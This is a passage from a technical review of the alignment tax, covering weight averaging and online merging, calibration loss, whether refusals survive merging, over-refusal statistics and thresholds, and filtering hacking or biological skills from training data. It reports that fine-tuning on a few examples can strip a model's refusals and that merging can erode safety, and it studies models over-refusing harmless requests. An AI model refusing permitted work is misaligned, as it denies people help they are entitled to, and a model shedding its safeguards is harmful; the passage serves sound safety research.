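Both averaged models scored higher on every measure. If the differences are real, neither Zephyr model was on the attainable frontier for these measures, and at least part of each model's loss was avoidable. But the differences are small. The larger gain in win rate is about 10 of the test's 805 prompts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not fully eliminate the tax, and leave the question of a theoretical minimum to future work.

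### Averaging during training

Lin and colleagues average the weights once, after training has ended. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that this can only trade one finished model's strengths against another's. They instead merge at every training step, so that training can still adjust to the result.

The method starts from the change that SFT made to the pretrained model, $\tau=\theta_{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$. At step $t$ of preference training, the optimiser proposes an update $\Delta_t$. Lu and colleagues first tried to merge the model's whole change so far with $\tau$ at each step, but training became unstable. They then merged only the new update:

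$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal F(\Delta_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal F(\tau).$$

Here $\mathcal F$ keeps each number with a fixed probability and otherwise sets it to zero. Each step therefore applies a random part of the usual update, plus a small change in the direction that SFT moved the weights. Another version keeps the largest numbers instead of a random selection. Where the two changes have opposite signs, it uses only the larger one.

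Lu and colleagues applied this to DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. The first number in each cell is the average on 12 tests of ability, and the second is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Averaged once | Merged at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 41.8 / 3.99 | 41.8 / 4.79 | 42.0 / 3.83 | 42.3 / 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 57.3 / 10.71 | 58.4 / 11.66 | 58.2 / 10.01 | 59.5 / 11.94 |
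| Llama 3 8B | 57.7 / 22.92 | 58.0 / 24.10 | 56.8 / 24.12 | 59.3 / 25.67 |

Merging at every step gave the best result in every row. But ordinary DPO caused no average loss of ability in any of these models, so there was little alignment tax to remove. Some individual scores did fall. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for not mixing languages in its answers dropped from 75.0 to 71.7 under ordinary DPO, but was 75.8 with merging at every step.

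Averaging the weights once left both Qwen models with a lower win rate than before DPO, so it cancelled the whole benefit of alignment on this test. Lin and colleagues' favourable result evidently doesn't hold for every model and training set.

It isn't clear why online merging works. The smallest model had its highest average on the ability tests with $\alpha=5\times10^{-7}$. At that value, a thousand steps add at most 0.05% of the SFT change, which seems too little to preserve much. The benefit might come from discarding most of each update, since training stayed stable even when the method dropped 99.95% of the numbers. However, an existing method that drops part of each update without adding any of the SFT change raised Llama's ability average by only 0.2 points over ordinary DPO, compared with 1.3 for online merging.

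Lu and colleagues also varied how often they merged, from every 5 steps to every 200. Merging less often lowered a chat-quality score substantially and ability-test scores by less, so the frequency seems to matter more for alignment than for forgetting. The method needs memory for a second set of numbers as large as the model. It doesn't always help. With IPO, a relative of DPO, it reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's average ability score from 58.1 to 57.0.

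Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, also build averaging into RLHF. They merge several separately trained models, move the result partway back towards the starting model, and start another round from there.

### Alignment also makes models overconfident

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that the alignment tax includes a neglected loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They measure it with the expected calibration error. This sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

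$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $b$. A model that is always 90% confident and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

A comparison of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families found that calibration got worse in all eight, including those whose accuracy improved. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8% after post-training, while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only half a percentage point of accuracy, but its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.45.

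Among the Gemma models, average confidence on GPQA rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy, so this doesn't look like lost knowledge. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides the model's scores by a constant before they become probabilities. It can lower confidence on every question without changing which answer ranks first, so it may repair much of this loss without changing the weights. Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labelled examples for each task and can't make a model more accurate.

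Averaging can do both. Hu and colleagues mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but straight-line averaging gave similar results. These are the accuracies on MMLU-Pro, with the calibration error after the slash:

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | An averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 / 0.02 | 39.8 / 0.53 | 44.3 / 0.22 |
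| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 / 0.04 | 47.8 / 0.48 | 51.9 / 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 / 0.04 | 32.8 / 0.47 | 37.8 / 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 / 0.06 | 43.1 / 0.45 | 45.8 / 0.19 |

Each averaged model is more accurate than both of its parents, by 1.9 to 5.0 points. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains, even though the table shows the best of nine mixtures. Hu and colleagues report that the benefit grows with model size. This holds for the Gemma models, but among the Qwen models the 3-billion-parameter one gained the most.

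One reason an average might beat both parents is that post-training moves the weights in a useful direction but too far. Hu and colleagues similarly describe instruction tuning as pushing the model into a narrow, overconfident solution, and averaging as moving it back towards a broader one. They don't have a formal theory of why accuracy rises above that of both parents. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages models trained for different rewards, found that the averages occasionally beat models trained directly on a combined reward. It suggests that averaging also evens out random variation between training runs.

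Extrapolating beyond the aligned model, with $\alpha$ above 1, severely damaged performance. At $\alpha=2$, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on competition mathematics fell from 55.8% to 0.6%.

### What a better midpoint proves

The Gemma model halfway between its parents beats the instruction-tuned version on both accuracy and calibration on MMLU-Pro. The instruction-tuned model was therefore not on the attainable frontier for those two measures. But the picture changes when we include what post-training was for:

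| Share of the instruction-tuned model (Gemma 3 12B) | MMLU-Pro | Following instructions (IFEval) | Competition mathematics | ToxiGen (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

The halfway model scores 4.3 points higher than the instruction-tuned model on knowledge but 29.6 points lower on instruction following. Because it follows instructions so much worse, this result doesn't show that the knowledge loss was unnecessary for a model that follows them well.

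The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model came much closer. With a share of 0.9, it scored 49.8% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above the pretrained model, and matched the instruction-tuned model on competition mathematics. Its instruction following fell only from 80.6% to 77.6%. At the same setting, Llama 3.1 8B's instruction following fell from 73.0% to 39.2%.

Replay or a different objective can reach weights far from the line between the original and instruction-tuned weights, so the tradeoffs along that line are weak evidence of what other training could achieve. Performance along the line also isn't always smooth. With straight-line averaging, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's instruction-following score went from 43% to 27% to 50% to 33% as the instruction-tuned model's share of the average rose from 0.3 to 0.6.

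### Does refusal survive averaging?

The results on ToxiGen, the safety test in the last column of the table, are a concern for anyone who wants to use averaging on a chat model. Moving Gemma's weights a tenth of the way back to the pretrained model's lowered its score from 86.4 to 58.2. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3. Hu and colleagues argue that an averaged model is never less safe than the pretrained one, which is already public, but the Qwen models with shares from 0.1 to 0.9 all scored a little lower than the pretrained Qwen.

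Still, ToxiGen may not test refusal. Hu and colleagues describe it as measuring toxic output, but the standard version in the software they used asks the model whether a statement is hateful. Gemma's score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 for shares from 0 to 0.5, as we would expect if those models gave the same answer every time. The averaged models may have become worse at recognising hateful statements without becoming more willing to write them. Scores on the second test, WMDP, changed little, but it measures hazardous knowledge, and a model can know how to make a weapon and still decline to explain it.

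Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, measured harmful answers directly, in the reverse of the alignment tax. They took chat models that already refused harmful requests, fine-tuned them on an ordinary skill with LoRA, and averaged the result with the original chat model. They chose $\alpha$ by performance on the new skill. The percentages of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, were:

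| Model and new skill | Skill: before → fine-tuned → averaged | Harmful answers: before → fine-tuned → averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical advice | 0.524 → 0.571 → 0.574 | 1.2 → 38.9 → 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 61.3 → 67.8 → 69.2 | 1.2 → 12.4 → 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical advice | 0.527 → 0.575 → 0.572 | 9.1 → 12.4 → 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 24.2 → 65.9 → 67.0 | 9.1 → 17.9 → 12.3 |

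In the first row, averaging recovered more than 90% of the lost safety and kept the whole gain in medical advice, as measured by similarity to doctors' replies. Learning medicine clearly did not require losing that safety. But the method of averaging mattered. Spherical interpolation left the same model with 24.3% harmful answers, perhaps because choosing $\alpha$ by medical skill alone led to a mixture closer to the fine-tuned model.

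We can't tell from these results whether averaging is a safe remedy for the alignment tax. In Farn and colleagues' experiments, the original model already refuses, so moving back towards it adds weights from a model that refuses. Moving back towards a model that hasn't had safety training would instead reduce the share of those weights. Farn and colleagues also tested only direct requests, without jailbreaks, and did not test for over-refusal.

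Refusal may not fade gradually as the safety-trained share of the weights shrinks. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved blocks of weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. Moving the MLP layers transferred most of the refusal behaviour, but adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. A selected subset of the MLP blocks balanced safety and usefulness better than all of them together. This somewhat supports treating layers differently when averaging, although Lin and colleagues chose their layers' averaging weights by reward and did not test refusals.

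A merged model can also keep refusing after it has largely lost the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify prompts as harmful or harmless and another to refuse harmful ones, then merged the two with four methods. The merged models still refused, but they largely lost the ability to classify. The refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as the classification training had, so it dominated the average. A test that counted only refusals would not detect this loss.

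More selective merging might avoid such problems. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LED-Merging, which finds the neurons most important for safety and for other tasks, then separates the updates that conflict. *ReasonAny* (2026) merges separately trained safety and reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, the size used in Huang and colleagues' work on the safety tax.

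The most direct test for the safety tax would be to average s1.1-32B with the version that lost half its reasoning score after training on DirectRefusal. Researchers would need to measure reasoning, harmful answers and over-refusal at many values of $\alpha$, since refusals could disappear abruptly between two values. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) already tests merged models on suitable safety benchmarks, one for harmful requests and another for over-refusal. If some averaged model regained most of the 31 lost points and still refused only the harmful requests, the regained part of the loss would have been avoidable without retraining.

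## Which conflicts between safety and ability can no training method remove?

Replay, restricted weight updates and averaging can restore ability that safety training damaged, but they can't help when safety and ability require incompatible behavior from the same model. A harmless request may look just like a harmful one, a useful skill may itself be dangerous, and a small model may lack the capacity to learn both safety and its other skills. These conflicts mostly affect borderline requests and subjects with both good and bad uses, such as hacking. They don't require a large model to get worse at unrelated skills such as algebra.

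### The case against any necessary loss

Let $H$ be the set of harmful requests and $\pi_0$ the model before safety training. Now define a new model that refuses everything in $H$ and otherwise copies the old one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\text{a refusal} & \text{if } x\in H,\\ \pi_0(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If no question on an ability test belongs to $H$, the new model gets exactly the old score. Developers can come close to this without changing the weights by placing a separate classifier in front of the model to block harmful requests. The model then gives the same answer to an equation in the prompt as it did before.

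Some researchers expect a negative tax, meaning that alignment would make models more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, argues that the significant tax traditionally predicted looks increasingly unlikely. The post also describes a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The survey measured opinions about research goals, so it is weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

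The argument from separate prompts seems right for algebra, where hardly any question is dangerous. But it depends on four assumptions, each of which fails in some cases: that requests in $H$ can be identified, that nobody has a good reason to make them, that refusing them is enough to prevent the harm, and that the model has enough capacity for both behaviours.

### Requests that look alike

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programming question that contains an alarming phrase. A model that refuses to answer it is making an avoidable mistake, because the wording makes the user's meaning clear. Other requests are ambiguous even on the most careful reading.

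Suppose a model gives every request a harm score and refuses when the score is above a threshold $t$. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful requests follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. To refuse 95% of the harmful requests, the model needs $t=d-1.645$. The share of harmless requests that it also refuses is

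$$1-\Phi(d-1.645),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table gives this share for three distances and three levels of safety:

| Distance $d$ between the means | Refusing 90% of harmful requests | Refusing 95% | Refusing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Better training can increase $d$, which reduces both errors, so a steep tradeoff at $d=2$ doesn't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable.

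By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best rule is to refuse a request $x$ when the ratio $P(x\mid\text{harmful})/P(x\mid\text{harmless})$ is high enough. No other rule refuses fewer harmless requests while refusing the same share of harmful ones. No training method can do better than this rule using the request alone, so when harmful and harmless requests overlap, a model must refuse some harmless ones or answer some harmful ones. For example, if a locksmith and a burglar type the same question, a model that sees only the question has to treat them alike. To do better, it would need more information, such as proof of the locksmith's trade, which training can't provide.

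Even a small overlap matters when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and $d=4$. Out of 100,000 requests, a model that refuses 95% of the harmful ones will refuse 95 harmful requests and about 925 harmless ones.

The best threshold also depends on what is at stake. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $c_H$ the cost of refusing a harmless request and $c_M$ the cost of answering a harmful one. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

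$$t^*=\frac d2+\frac1d\,\ln\frac{(1-q)\,c_H}{q\,c_M}.$$

If answering a harmful request does ten times as much damage because the model is more capable, the refusal threshold should fall by $\ln(10)/d$, or about 0.58 at $d=4$. Starting from the 95% threshold, this raises the share of harmful requests refused to 98.7% and the share of harmless requests refused from 0.9% to 3.8%. A stronger model may therefore be right to refuse more harmless requests than a weaker one, even if it distinguishes them from harmful requests equally well.

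Anthropic made such a choice with Claude Fable 5.1, according to the system card, a technical report published with the model. It gave the model's classifiers a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and it expects them to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses. They still make fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, so better classification has offset some of the extra blocking caused by the wider margin.

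Another forum post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the system card*, says that roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries triggered Fable 5's safeguards and went to a weaker model. It argues that the realistic alternative was to give users the weaker model for every query. Compared with that, the safeguards give users a more capable system, even if it is less capable than an unrestricted Fable 5.

### How close are current models to the limit?

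Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on both kinds of error. Other language models judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, together with harmful prompts for comparison. The last column gives the distance $d$ that would produce both error rates under the normal distributions above:

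| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | can't be calculated |

The distances are rough because a model can respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing it. But they suggest that the models differ a great deal in how well they separate the two kinds of prompt, as well as in how cautious they are. The Qwen model did better than the Llama model on both measures, so Llama's level of safety did not require refusing 11% of harmless prompts. Falcon removed the last 0.16% of unsafe answers but refused almost 12 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen, which looks more like a real tradeoff.

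Across all 21 models, the rates of unsafe answers and over-refusals were almost uncorrelated ($r=-0.032$). Within any one model, though, lowering the threshold for refusal still increases both correct refusals and over-refusals. Comparisons between models hide this tradeoff because models differ greatly in how well they distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The rates of unsafe answers also varied substantially with the choice of judge, while the rates of over-refusal were stable, so Qwen's advantage in over-refusal is the more reliable result.

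Many of the mistaken refusals look easy to avoid. Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, though nothing in such a message is ambiguous. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. Hasan and Biswas also found that refusal patterns were fairly stable across sizes and generations within a model family, and they infer that the goals of post-training matter more than size.

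Over-refusal can be much worse when requests are spoken. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests audio models with harmless queries that sound harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. The queries are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't represent everyday use. A model's rate could change noticeably with the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), so the weights alone don't determine how much a model over-refuses. Instructions to scrutinise requests more closely made some models refuse more, but had little effect on others or even reduced their refusals in certain categories.

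This is the practical form of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Bai and colleagues found in their preference models. It persists in some newer systems. Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious hacking requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. According to its system card, Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. If Sonnet 5's result is a tradeoff, a model with better judgement can probably avoid most of it.

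### Exam questions that trigger the safeguards

The separate-prompts argument also depends on ability tests avoiding dangerous subjects, and science exams may not. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Claude Fable 5 by the evaluation firm Vals AI. When Fable 5 refused a question, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. The score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, was 93.18% with these substitute answers and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The firm's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

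The drop of almost 38 points didn't come from forgotten science and was avoidable, though it looks like a huge alignment tax. Anthropic allowed Opus 4.8 to answer the same questions, and Opus evidently got most of them right, so the answers can't have been too dangerous to give. The loss would be unavoidable only under a policy that forbade every model from giving those answers.

### When the skill itself is the danger

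Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Zheng and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove a chat model's refusals. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has a reason to keep a dangerous skill out of the model altogether, but then people with good reasons to use the skill can't use it either.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as post-training grew. It traced this ability to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the public version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

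Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still very capable at hacking. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The version with the security data had gained about 57 points over K3, and removing the data reversed only a sixth of that gain.

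One explanation is that most of the skill comes from general programming ability. Someone who understands the Linux kernel well enough to repair it already knows much of what an attacker needs. If so, reducing the score much further would also make the model worse at ordinary programming, whatever the training method. But the filter may have missed relevant material, or the base model may have learned it in pretraining, before the stages that Moonshot changed. We can't tell from the two scores which explanation is right.

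They also don't show whether the removal damaged harmless skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the company's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%. So the model did well at coding even with the security data removed. But it also had far more post-training than K3, which could hide a modest loss. A proper test would compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro on ordinary coding, as Moonshot did for exploits.

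Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old code for flaws. If so, some of the 9.5 points are a loss to defenders as well as to attackers. This part of the tax is unavoidable by definition, because the developer set out to remove that ability. Better methods can keep the loss from spreading to other abilities.

Claude Opus 5 is a somewhat encouraging example here. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model falls short of its stronger relatives in offensive hacking and on biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. It is still comparable to Claude Fable 5 on many general evaluations. The two models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

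Experiments on smaller models give a better idea of how the side effects change with model size. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, aiming to leave unrelated abilities intact. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and prevented the targeted abilities about as well as existing post-training safeguards.

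In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and went beyond filtering by adding steps between ordinary training steps that increased the model's error on medical text. To teach their 1-billion-parameter model as much medicine as an unfiltered model knew, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat worsened the model's predictions on the text it was supposed to keep learning from. This tradeoff improved as models grew, so part of the side effect seems to come from limited model size.

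*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering out a subject reduced performance on it more in larger models. This stronger effect improves safety, but it also makes larger models less useful to people with legitimate reasons to use them for that subject.

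The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. This omission hinders people who want to design a dangerous virus, but it may also hinder people who study vaccines. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also mentions a technique that can produce two models, one without the dangerous ability and another with it for trusted users. Two models can meet needs that a single model can't, provided that the developer can decide whom to trust and keep the second model's weights secure.

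### Running out of room

A model of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information. If it is already full and safety training adds $K$ bits, it must lose about $K$ bits of something else. Marek and colleagues saw this kind of conflict in tiny models trained on English and then Spanish.

A large model should lose very little ability from storing a safety policy alone. Suppose a detailed policy takes 10 million bits, roughly the size of a long book in plain text. At 2 bits per parameter, the low end of the estimates that Marek and colleagues cite, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits. The policy would take up about 0.06% of that capacity, compared with more than 80% in a model with 6 million parameters.

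This counts only stored information, not the computation a network can do in a single pass, so it may understate the problem. Judging whether a request is harmful could compete with other computation even when the network has plenty of storage. Developers can usually get around such limits by adding parameters or a separate safety classifier, which makes the system slower and more expensive instead of less capable.

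### Young's geometric theory

Young's theory describes a different sort of crowding, in which the model's internal directions for safety and ability overlap. It treats the model's activations at one layer as a point in $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ is now the model's width. A unit vector $v^*$ points toward greater safety. For each ability $i$, a unit vector $c_i$ points in the direction that raises its test score fastest. The ability vectors span the capability subspace $C$.

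Safety training moves the activations by a vector $\delta$. To a first approximation, safety then rises by $\langle v^*,\delta\rangle$ and ability $i$ by $\langle c_i,\delta\rangle$. The length of $\delta$ can't exceed a budget $B$, which stands for the KL penalty that keeps a trained model near its starting point. Young defines the tax rate as

$$\tau=\lVert P_C v^*\rVert^2,$$

where $P_C$ projects a vector onto the capability subspace. With a single ability at an angle $\alpha$ to the safety direction, this is $\cos^2\alpha$. If the developer insists that no ability may change at all, $\delta$ has to stay at right angles to $C$, and the largest possible gain in safety is

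$$B\sqrt{1-\tau}.$$

At 60 degrees, the tax rate is 0.25 and the model can still make about 87% of the safety gain without disturbing the ability:

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain that leaves the ability unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 60° | 0.25 | 87% |
| 45° | 0.50 | 71% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0° | 1 | 0% |

The name "tax rate" is somewhat misleading. Because squaring removes the sign, the rate measures how closely safety and ability are tied together, but not whether a step towards safety raises or lowers the ability. At 60 degrees, a step straight towards safety raises the ability by half the length of the step. At 120 degrees, the same step lowers it by half. Both angles have a tax rate of 0.25, but only the second involves a tax in the usual sense.

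A larger budget can also remove a conflict. At 120 degrees, a developer can get the full safety gain with no loss of ability by allowing a step about 15% longer. The developer chooses the KL penalty, so a limit that disappears when the penalty is relaxed isn't a limit on all training methods. Within the theory, only $\tau=1$ rules out a gain in safety that leaves every ability unchanged. The theory is less reliable for longer steps, because it describes small changes near one starting model and the directions may turn as the model moves.

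Young's most useful idea is to split the tax rate into two parts. Some abilities overlap with safety because the tasks have something in common. Others overlap only because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. If $\gamma_i$ is the overlap that would remain in an infinitely wide model, and $m'$ abilities overlap only by accident, then under simple assumptions

$$\tau\approx\sum_i\gamma_i^2+\frac{m'}{d}.$$

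The second term arises because the squared inner product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$. With 100 such abilities, the second term is 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000. The first term doesn't change with model size, and the second doesn't shrink either if the number of abilities grows in proportion to the width.

Young suggests advanced chemistry as an example of a permanent conflict, because making medicines and making poisons draw on the same knowledge. Researchers could test this prediction by measuring the tax rate for each ability in models of increasing width and seeing which rates level off above zero. The disagreement over whether scale solves the problem would then be about particular skills.

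The theory also covers conflicts between two safety goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Let $\rho$ be the inner product of their directions, and $a$ and $b$ their inner products with an ability that has to stay fixed. The effective angle $\theta$ between the goals is then given by

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\rho-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

If $\rho=0$, $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, holding the ability fixed narrows the angle from 90 to about 71 degrees. Young concludes that protecting an ability can ease the conflict between the goals. This is true only if we measure each gain against its maximum, which the constraint reduces. A constraint can't make new combinations of gains possible, and in this example the largest equal gain for both goals, in absolute terms, is $0.71B$ with or without it.

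### Has anyone measured the angle?

Young's paper contains no experiments. Young shows that the geometry is consistent with several earlier results, including those on null-space training and weight averaging, but acknowledges that any theory with an adjustable overlap would also fit them. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the angle since.

The theory depends on a model representing safety and ability as straight directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a related idea on five small Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the new update that lay in this subspace.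 Both kinds of training were more effective this way than when they kept the part that lay in random directions. The subspace seemed to contain directions in which the model is easy to change, whether the change is helpful or harmful.

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. Removing the candidate directions from the update reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematics performance, and by more than removing random directions did. The researchers conclude that safety is highly entangled with general learning.

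The findings of Ponkshe and colleagues give reason to doubt that safety has its own subspace, but they don't refute Young's theory. The theory allows any amount of entanglement between safety and ability, and strong entanglement would appear as a high tax rate. Ponkshe and colleagues also looked mainly at changes in weights, while Young's angle concerns activations, and they tested only some of the possible subspaces. Niu and colleagues kept safety updates away from the inputs that general tasks use, which made models safer with almost no loss in mathematics. It may be easier to find directions that abilities don't need than directions that serve only safety.

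*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) provides the closest thing to a measured angle. It compares features for safety with features that identify a text's language. In a Gemma model, the cosine between their directions was between 0.077 and 0.129, or about 83 to 86 degrees. For Hindi in a Qwen model, it was 0.570, or about 55 degrees. Squaring these cosines, as Young does, gives rates of at most 0.02 for Gemma and 0.32 for Hindi in Qwen.

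A model can recognise Hindi without being good at it, so these values don't measure the alignment tax on an ability. They show that the overlap can vary widely between models and languages. Two random directions in a few thousand dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so even the Gemma values are larger than chance would produce.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* derives an "unavoidable" alignment tax from a different quantity, the Fisher information. It estimates how much fine-tuning an aligned model for a new task damages its alignment, using the same formula as Springer and colleagues. A cap on this damage limits how much the model can improve at the new task. The formula again relies on an approximation that holds near the starting model. Changing the pretraining data produces a different starting model, with different sensitivities and angles, so neither theory gives a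 minimum alignment tax for every possible way of training.

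## How should the tradeoff be measured?

To measure the tradeoff, researchers need to compare the ability of models that started from the same weights and are now equally safe. Most published figures come from comparing one trained model with one baseline. That can establish a loss as large as DirectRefusal's, but not a loss of a few points, which is the size of many disputed losses.

A sound procedure has five steps:

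1. Fix the baseline, and state which question it answers.
2. Train with each method at many settings, putting equal effort into each.
3. Compare ability between models at the same level of safety.
4. Report each method's whole frontier, with the uncertainty of its points.
5. Repeat the comparison on tests that played no part in choosing the settings.

### The baseline can change the sign

Huang and colleagues measured the loss from their two safety datasets against the reasoning model s1.1-32B, but we can also measure it against the Qwen chat model behind s1.1-32B. The table gives the change in average reasoning accuracy, then the change in the percentage of harmful answers:

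| Safety data | Against the reasoning model | Against the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | −7.1 / −29.6 | +15.6 / +14.1 |
| DirectRefusal | −30.9 / −59.6 | −8.3 / −15.9 |

SafeChain looks like a safety measure with a moderate alignment tax when compared with the reasoning model. The same weights reason much better than the chat model but give almost twice as many harmful answers.

Using the pretrained model as the baseline can turn a tax into a gain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested many models under uniform conditions. On MATH500, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6%, its chat version 77.1%, and s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on the chat version, 80.8%. If safety training then lowered s1.1-7B to 75%, the tax would be 5.8 points against the reasoning model and 2.1 against the chat model, but there would be a gain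 of 10.4 points over the pretrained model.

The right baseline for measuring the effect of safety training is the model immediately before that training. Even then, some of the capability loss may come from further training of any kind. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) raises a similar problem with comparing datasets of different sizes, because the model trained on the larger dataset has also been trained for more steps.

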